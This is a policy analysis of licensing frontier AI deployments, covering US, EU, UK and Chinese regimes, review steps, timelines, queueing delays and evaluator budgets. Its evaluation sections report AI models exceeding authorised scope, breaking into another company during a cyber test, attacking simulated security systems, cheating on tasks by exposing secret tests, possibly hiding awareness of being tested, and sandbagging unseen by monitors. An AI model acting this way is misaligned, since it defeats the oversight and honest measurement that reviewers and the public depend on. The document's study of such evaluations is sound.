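# Speed and Substantive Review in Licensing Frontier AI Deployments

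## What a deployment licence is, and how frontier models are released today

A deployment licence is a public authority's permission to release an AI model, without which the release is unlawful. Proposals for such a licence concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies would need a regulator's approval before deploying these models, as they do before selling new medicines and passenger aircraft. Deployment means making a model available to anyone outside the team that built it, whether through a trial with a dozen chosen partners or a public launch.

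Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence of this kind. China has a filing system for public AI services that at least one leading scholar regards as close to a licence in practice. A common worry is that licensing would be too slow, since developers release new models every few weeks and approval by several authorities can take far longer. One suggested remedy is a single licensing office that receives the application, organises all the checks and issues one decision. Whether this would speed up approval without reducing the checks depends on which steps cause the delay.

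### Licences, filings, tests and bans

If the authority does nothing about a finished model, the developer cannot deploy it under a licensing law, unless the law treats silence as consent after a deadline. Under most other arrangements, the developer can deploy it.

Notification only requires the developer to tell the authority something. The EU's AI Act uses this approach for the largest models. A developer whose model passes 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) in training has two weeks to tell the European Commission, and need not wait for a reply. Registration adds an entry on an official list, in principle after only a check that the papers are complete. But an official who can decline to make the entry can turn the register into a licence without any change in the law. In voluntary testing, a government body examines the model before release by agreement with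 the developer, who may lawfully ignore the result. Where the authority can only stop a model after release, the release is lawful until the authority steps in, and it must find the problem and act while people are already using the product. If the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download and run the model, and stopping it may no longer be possible.

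A licensing authority can license a model it should have refused or restricted (a false approval), or refuse or restrict a model that was safe enough to release (a false refusal). A false approval mostly harms third parties who had no say in the release, such as a hospital whose network an attacker enters with the model's help. The developer also faces lawsuits and lost reputation, and the officials who signed the licence may lose their careers. After a false refusal, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market, and would-be users lose whatever they would have done with the model. Those users seldom find out what they lost. Because nobody can point to the security hole that a small bank would have closed with a better tool, licensing officials are mostly under pressure to avoid false approvals.

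The effects of delay should be counted too. A safe model that waits eight weeks for its licence is in effect wrongly refused for that time. Delaying a dangerous model prevents it from doing harm during the wait, but has lasting value only if someone uses the time to find the fault or prepare for what the model can do.

### From Senate testimony to executive order

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a capability threshold. He also suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued instead for rules for particular uses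 of AI.

That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea more carefully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting duties to give regulators visibility into developers' work, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. They included licensing among these mechanisms, as a stronger option than self-certification or ordinary supervision, and warned that heavy rules could slow innovation and favour established firms. In September the subcommittee's chair and ranking member, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a bipartisan framework with an independent oversight body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. The conditions concerned the firm's programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, which made the scheme more like licensing a bank than approving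 a drug. A deployment licence is permission only to release a model, which the 2023 proposals tended not to separate from permission to be a developer or to train a model.

Congress enacted none of this. The Biden White House instead secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) see the Trump administration's June 2026 order as continuing that approach with a focus on cybersecurity. They report that some commentators welcomed the order as measured, some feared it was a step towards prescriptive regulation, and others thought a voluntary scheme too weak for the threat that certain models present.

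Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that President Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other figures in the technology industry. One point of contention was how long the government's early access to a model should last. A previous draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order sets the period at 30 days. None of the parties seems to have published an estimate of how long a useful examination takes, which is the first figure needed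 to choose a limit. The dispute has since moved to bills in Congress, including the American AI Security Act.

### Thirty voluntary days in the United States

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is order number 14409, dated 2 June 2026. Its third section gives a group of departments 60 days to build two things. The first is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

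The other is a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Finally, the developer can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early to harden critical infrastructure.

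The 30 days run up to the planned release to those other trusted partners, although people often describe them as a review before public release, which may come later still. They limit how long the government may look at the model. A review clock usually means the time a law gives an authority to decide, but here the government does not have to reach a decision by the end of the period, and the developer does not need one to go ahead. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

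The scheme may be less voluntary in practice. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access to new models* notes that several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, had agreed a month earlier to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. Levi and colleagues point out that the order doesn't penalise companies that stay out, but they may be less likely to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expect that wide participation could make the scheme a de facto standard. They add that because the criteria are classified, developers may not be able to tell beforehand whether a model meets the threshold. These are law firms' forecasts, written for clients within weeks of the signing, and they describe incentives more than events. Still, the incentives are real, and a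 scheme that firms dare not decline can delay them as much as a licence would, without the certainty a licence provides.

The order also shows how quickly the number of offices involved grows, even in a process with no power to refuse anyone anything. Three departments lead the work, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. BGR compared the signed text with the May draft and found an added step at Commerce. The draft went directly to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, while the final version goes through the Secretary first.

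### Duties without prior approval in Europe

Unlike the voluntary arrangement in the United States, the EU's rules are binding, but they also let developers release a general-purpose model without prior permission. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission supervises developers and can act against a model already on the market. Levi and colleagues note, however, that data protection authorities in the EU and the UK may expect developers to consult them before release if a planned deployment leaves a high risk to individuals.

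Britain has no deployment licence either. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before deployment by arrangement with the leading developers. Levi and colleagues think this gives government a more institutionalised role than the American framework does, although it is equally voluntary.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval before release, under its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the measures jointly with the authorities responsible for economic planning, education, science, industry, police and broadcasting. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They do not apply to a company or laboratory that develops a model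 without offering it to the Chinese public.

Article 17 requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, as 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. In practice, providers make an algorithm filing with the central Cyberspace Administration and a separate generative AI filing with its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The provincial office passes the generative AI filing to the national regulator, which publishes a filing number once it has approved the service, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau. The same guide describes a lighter track for products that only call a model someone else has already filed, which local offices handle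 as a registration.

The two filings also differ in timing. Under the general rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Guangzhou guide quotes, a provider must file the algorithm within ten working days of starting its service, so this filing is a notification. For the model filing, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes an obligation to register the model and pass a security assessment before deployment.

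Scholars disagree about whether to call the result registration or licensing. In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Huyue Zhang relays lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence, while Matt Sheehan finds that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing by withholding official acceptance. They may partly be describing different tracks and dates, since a firm that calls a filed model has a much easier path than one that brings its own. For a company with its own model and a public product, Sheehan's description fits the national procedure better, because the company gets no filing number unless the regulator acts. Missing permits have also had commercial consequences. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app-store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps related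 to ChatGPT because they lacked the permits China required, in that case under older rules on synthetic media.

The system handles many cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of 20 November, gives the latest totals. Earlier totals appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

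| Running total at | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The national regulator thus completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. These filings are for services, and ABC Color cautions that the totals are not counts of models or companies. Most of the services are presumably far from the frontier. The notice also lists only one service whose filed details changed during those two months. This suggests that routine model updates seldom reopen a filing, though the regulator does not explain in the notice what counts as a change.

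None of this shows how long an applicant waits. An office that completes 66 filings a month could take three weeks or most of a year over each, depending on how many it handles at once. The notice lists only completed filings and gives no figures for refusals, withdrawals or processing time. Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial compliance site, says a model filing takes three to six months, with two rounds of review. This figure is neither official nor scholarly, and deserves only as much trust as any vendor's claim. If it is right, about 200 to 400 filings would be in progress at any time at the autumn's pace.

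The Chinese assessment also looks for different things from the American benchmark. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) says that a 2025 national standard, the basic safety requirements for generative AI services, is the de facto yardstick for registering large models. The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists AI developers such as MiniMax and 01.AI among the organisations behind the standard. Providers must respect "core socialist values" and keep prohibited content out of their answers, and Tech Jack Solutions lists a keyword blocklist and a bank of questions the model must refuse among the documents for a filing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats the regime as a foundation that China could extend to more severe, system-level threats, which implies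 that it does not yet fully cover them. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a state can make large numbers of AI services wait for a registration number, but weak evidence about how long a search for dangerous capabilities would take.

### Why a few weeks matter

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index and has measured how long each leading model held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

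Of the periods discussed in the bargaining over the executive order, 14 days is under a third of the typical seven-week lead, 30 days is about three fifths of it, and 90 days is nearly double it. If a developer could start selling only after a 90-day review, its model would quite often no longer be the best available on release, at least where rivals had not had to wait.

The seven-week figure needs careful interpretation, however, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. It says that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically clear changes counted. The margins can be tiny. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 did not count as a new leader because it scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Some leads also ended because the same company released a better model,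 rather than because a competitor overtook it. OpenAI's o1, for example, displaced OpenAI's o1-mini.

A delay that falls equally on every developer moves all the release dates but doesn't change their order. A developer is harmed when it is delayed more than a rival, either because its application sits in the queue while the rival's goes through or because the rival is abroad and needs no licence. The harm from a foreign rival depends on how close the competition is. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 on Epoch AI's index, about what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. With a gap of that size, a review of three or four weeks would not by itself put a Chinese developer ahead, but a six-month review might. The gap can narrow, and any delay also keeps users from the benefits of a safe model.

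Releases also come in clusters. Epoch AI's table shows that Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models between 16 and 24 April 2026. A licensing office covering all six would have received six large applications within nine days, and the last model in line would have waited for reasons unrelated to its safety.

A better-organised office could hope to remove that last sort of waiting. A day of delay is waste if removing it would not change the rates of false approval and false refusal, as when a file lies unread or a second agency repeats a test that the first has done properly. Days in which testers are still finding out what the model can do are the review itself, and an office that cuts them decides with less information. Other days are neither waste nor review, such as those in which hospitals and utilities use early access to repair their systems before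 the model reaches everyone else.

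## What a substantive safety review examines, and how long it takes

Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators already do most of the work that a licensing office would have to do, under agreements with one another. Their experience gives some idea of what each step needs and how quickly it can be done.

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before release and study them afterwards. Similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier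 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but NIST did not say how long any of them took. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The file and the model

A review starts with the developer's file, which describes how the company trained the model, what its own tests found, which safeguards it has added and who will get access. The office uses the file to draw up a test plan. Reading the file takes a few days, and most further delay comes from waiting for the developer to answer questions. When METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a guide to running the model with OpenAI's coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims.

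Testers then need the model itself, preferably both with its safeguards, to see what an ordinary user could get out of it, and without them, to see what an attacker would have after breaking through them or stealing the weights. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning, which is the working text it writes before answering. NIST says that developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. OpenAI has also built special configurations for government testers and shared unpublished design details with them, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account.

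This step produces a secure connection and a test program that works on the new model. An evaluator that has tested the developer's previous model can probably finish it within days. A first application would take longer, because lawyers and security staff have to agree on terms. The CAISI agreements settle many of those terms in advance.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

For cyber misuse, testers combine automated benchmarks with expert testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and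 a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the threshold in its safety policy that requires stronger safeguards even during development.

Outside evaluators also test models on targets they choose themselves. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty class.

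Computers can run many copies of a test at once, so testing takes at least roughly as long as the longest single attempt, plus the time people need to read what the model did. In one exercise, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs, an average of fewer than nine for each model on each network. More runs make an estimate more precise, but with diminishing returns. AISI has published a tool that keeps testing where a result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. This is one of the few ways to shorten a review while losing almost no information.

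The test environment can take longer to build than the test takes to run, and an office that rushed building it could cause the harm it was testing for. AISI gave the agents in that exercise live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI counts 19 events in which agents went beyond what AISI had authorised, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has since changed its security arrangements and says that work remains.

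Biological and chemical tests measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Question sets on laboratory methods take hours to run, and specialists need days or weeks to judge whether the answers would help. The most direct evidence comes from studies in which beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task, some with the model and some without it. Such a study lasts as long as the laboratory work does, so it seems unlikely to fit inside a 30-day window. An office would more likely rely on earlier studies and assess how much more capable the new model is than the models tested in them.

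Loss-of-control tests check whether a model acts against its instructions, evades supervision or could carry out AI research without people. One approach is to measure whether the model is capable enough for such behaviour to be dangerous. METR mainly did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it judged that capability still limits catastrophic risk more than the model's inclinations do. Another approach is to tempt the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did by giving models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Such tests show how a model behaves under particular conditions, and reviewers spend much of their time designing conditions it has not met before.

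### Attacks on the safeguards, and the developer's own security

Red-teamers try to persuade or trick the model into giving help it should refuse. They need to test the safeguards in the form users will encounter, which usually exists only near the end of development. They produce a list of successful attacks, or "jailbreaks", and an estimate of how hard each was to find.

This search has no natural end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with the model, describes a test that gives an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model withstands all of them. More attempts can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The minimum duration therefore depends on how determined an attacker the office wants to imitate, and the law or the office has to decide that in advance. Otherwise testers and the developer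 can always disagree about whether another week is needed.

The office should also check whether someone could steal the model or misuse it inside the company. It would review security plans and access logs, conduct interviews, and perhaps attempt a break-in. For Astra, OpenAI says it encrypted the saved versions of the model, tightened access to them, isolated its systems more strictly and monitored all use of the model with tools. An inspector could verify most of this before the model is finished, and could reuse the findings for the next model if little had changed. NIST describes the CAISI agreements as covering model testing and research, so a licensing office would probably have to develop this kind of inspection itself.

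### Fixes, retests and the written judgement

When testers find a fault, the developer repairs it and the office tests again. This takes at least as long as the repair plus the time to repeat every test the repair could have affected. A new filter may take days and leave the model's abilities unchanged. Retraining takes longer and can change those abilities, so the office also has to repeat the capability tests. OpenAI's retest of Astra included the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and a new round of attacks. The new round was still under way on 1 September, two days before release.

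Repairs can take longer than testing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It also paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. No authority ordered these delays. Counting such weeks as review time would make a licensing office's statistics look worse, which is why many laws stop the review clock while the applicant works.

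At the end of a review, someone has to write down what the tests found, how certain the findings are and whether they justify release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a useful example because the dates are public. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. In the full 21-page document, CAISI states its conclusions with care, writing that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out.

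Confidentiality can add time at this stage and limit what the public learns. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing statute could give the office access to such information without letting the applicant block conclusions based on it.

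The American centre, CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. Without dated reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's tests are getting faster or just less thorough.

### How long testing has taken

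Few figures have been published on how long safety reviews take, and none covers a full review. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025, and examined whether the model was capable enough to pose certain loss-of-control dangers. METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended) or its usefulness for biological, chemical or other misuse. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access METR received but gives no dates.

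CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 took at most 22 days from the model's release to completion. It covered general and cyber capabilities, safeguards on biological questions, jailbreaks, and agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over a model acting for a user. The evaluation was easier to finish quickly because anyone could download the weights, so CAISI did not have to negotiate access, and because the model was already out, so there was no cycle of fixes and retests.

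These two cases suggest that a prepared team can do a serious partial evaluation in three or four weeks. The 30 days in the White House order are about right for that, but tight for all the steps described above. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, which would have been less time than either case took.

Developers have sometimes allowed much less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 said the company had allowed six months for that model, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

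Both sides may be partly right. Automation cuts the days needed to run a known test. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, and the GPT-4 testers were presumably still discovering such dangers in their third month. The number of days alone doesn't show whether the newer reviews were worse, because testers may find more in a week with good tools and full access than in a month without them.

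### Why more time does not always settle the question

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's time horizon from one set of runs. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. It sometimes hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

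| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Another month of the same runs would have narrowed the intervals but not closed the gap between 11 and 270 hours, which comes from the scoring rule. If a law required extra safeguards above 100 hours, the same model would fall well below the threshold or far above it depending on the scoring rule, which the law might not specify. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks, and new runs by a model that keeps cheating would not replace it. Replacing it requires better tasks, which someone has to write before the application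 arrives.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. This basis is reasonable for a model thought to be well short of the threshold, but it would be weak grounds for licensing a model close to the threshold, because the trend is only an average and the applicant would be providing much of the evidence.

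Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator with early access, found the model far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without saying so.

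OpenAI's findings on Astra make the second possibility harder to dismiss. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This shows only that Astra can sandbag when told to, and OpenAI says it breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, the findings make a low score on a danger test less reassuring.

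A clean result is therefore ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught them to escape detection. A licensing office can hardly refuse a licence because a model showed too few faults, but it can ask for the monitoring records and training history that would help distinguish a safer model from one that is better at escaping detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot make this distinction, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A longer test period with the same limited access would not help much.

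Reviewers can learn more from running a different test than from running a longer one. Before release, OpenAI found that Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that the victims rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models. The two findings are compatible because the tests put the model in different situations, but an office that had only repeated OpenAI's tests would have missed the supply-chain attacks.

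This is an argument for independent testers with their own methods, though using them adds days to a review. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the American threshold and decides which models cross it. She proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. She accepts that this would take longer, but considers the delay manageable because these centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

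### Starting before the model is finished

An authority can avoid much of the wait without shortening any test. In a rolling review, the applicant submits evidence as it becomes available, and the authority starts work before the application is complete. The European Medicines Agency did this with the BioNTech–Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine. It began reading data on 6 October 2020, received the formal application on 1 December and recommended approval on 21 December. The formal review took only about three weeks because the agency had already read much of the data.

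While a frontier model is still being trained, the office can inspect the developer's security, agree the test plan and build the test environment. It can also try its tests on a checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints with fewer guardrails, according to *OpenAI Brings Outside Experts Into Its Pre-Launch Safety Checks*, a summary of the company's programme by the trade site Stan Ventures. The American order could allow something similar, since developers can approach the government during a model's development.

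Other work needs the final model, because late training can add abilities and developers often finish the safeguards last. In the Financial Times report, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff complained that the company had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were "basically identical". An outsider can't check such a claim without testing both, so a careful office would use a checkpoint to prepare and then repeat the full set of tests on the final model.

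An illustrative timetable shows how much time this could save. It allows 21 days for preparing and running the tests, which is close to CAISI's 22 days for GLM-5.2. The other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Late submission: days after the final model | Early submission: days before the final model | Early submission: days after the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file and agree the test plan | 5 | 5 | 1 |
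| Set up access and test environment | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Test capabilities and attack safeguards, in parallel | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Developer repairs faults | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Retest | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Write the judgement | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Wait after the final model** | **40** | | **28** |

The table omits the security inspection because it can run alongside the other steps. Even if it took two weeks, it would not lengthen either wait.

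Early submission saves 12 days, and the final model still goes through every test. The saving could be larger if the trial run reveals the faults early enough for the developer to repair them before finishing the model. The final tests may then find nothing to fix, which would remove the last repair and retest and cut the wait to 19 days. A model submitted late with no faults would still take 31 days.

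Early submission takes the review team 52 days, compared with 36 for late submission, mostly because the team runs the main tests twice. These figures exclude the developer's repairs. Some of the extra work will be wasted when a developer abandons a model or changes it heavily after the trial run. The office could avoid the extra work by accepting checkpoint results in place of tests on the final model, but it would then be licensing a model it had only partly examined.

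## Staff, money and the length of the queue

A 40-day review finishes 40 days after the application arrives only if a team is free to start it immediately. If the testers are working on another company's model, the application waits, and in a busy office the wait can last several times as long as the review. The length of the wait depends mainly on utilisation, the share of the review team's capacity that incoming applications take up.

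### How delay grows as a team fills up

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single team. Let λ be the number of applications that arrive in an average month, and μ the number the team could finish in a month if it never ran out of work. The mean time from filing to decision, in months, is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The denominator is the team's spare capacity. Suppose the team can finish 2.5 reviews a month, or one every 12 days. With two applications a month, the spare capacity is half a review a month and W is two months. An application waits 48 days, and its review takes 12. With 2.25 applications a month, the spare capacity falls to a quarter of a review and W rises to four months. A one-eighth increase in applications therefore doubles W, although each review takes no longer.

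| Applications a month | Utilisation | Mean time from filing to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 24 days |
| 2 | 80% | 2 months |
| 2.25 | 90% | 4 months |
| 2.375 | 95% | 8 months |
| 2.5 or more | 100% or more | No stable average: the queue keeps growing |

The rise is so steep because a team cannot use the idle hours of a quiet week to review applications that arrive in a busy one. A team with plenty of spare capacity clears a burst of applications before the next one arrives, but a team working near capacity still has files left over when the next burst comes.

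The formula assumes that applications arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary widely around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that the team reviews one application at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws and that the arrival and review rates stay the same long enough for the average to settle. The assumption about review times may be too pessimistic. If every review took exactly 12 days, the mean time with two applications a month would be 1.2 months instead of two, so an office can shorten the mean time just by making its review times more uniform.

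The assumption about arrivals is too optimistic, because developers release models in clusters. If applications came in groups of three, with the monthly total unchanged, every average in the table would double. If the six developers in the April 2026 cluster had all filed on their release dates, and a team with no other work had needed 12 days for each model, the last of them would have waited about nine weeks for a decision.

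By the same arithmetic, a little extra capacity can shorten delays a lot. With 2.25 applications arriving a month, raising the team's capacity from 2.5 to three reviews a month cuts the mean delay from four months to 40 days. The office can do this by hiring a fifth more testers or by cutting the average review from 12 days to 10. Shorter reviews need no extra budget and improve decision times as much as hiring does, so an overloaded office will be tempted to check less. Anyone who judges the office by speed alone won't notice.

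A deadline changes who suffers from the shortage. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk, a developer could deploy the model if the government missed the deadline. If the period ran from filing, the simple queue above would leave 37% of applications undecided after two months with two arriving each month, or 61% with 2.25 arriving, and developers could deploy those models without a finished review.

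### What the existing evaluators have to work with

The American centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has very little money. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at about $15 million. That included a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from a federal technology fund. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. The loan period is over, so the centre may well have less money now than in the spring.

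Several people have proposed more funding. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year, but he told a House hearing that it needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP estimated the costs of a minimal centre, which would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models, and of a full one, which could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it.

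| Budget for the American centre | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 10 |
| The same with the loan | 15 |
| Obernolte's bill | 20 |
| IFP's minimal centre | 26 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| IFP's full centre | 84 |
| Obernolte's own estimate of the need | about 100 |

None of these sums is for a licensing office. A body that could refuse a licence would also have to inspect companies' security, write decisions that hold up in court, and examine every model that qualified. IFP may also underestimate the cost of updating tests, because it expects the centre to use them for many years before they need major updates. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench suggests that some tests become too easy much sooner.

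Britain has committed far more money and staff than the United States. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts the funding at about eight times, apparently because it leaves out the loan. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million without saying over how many years. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

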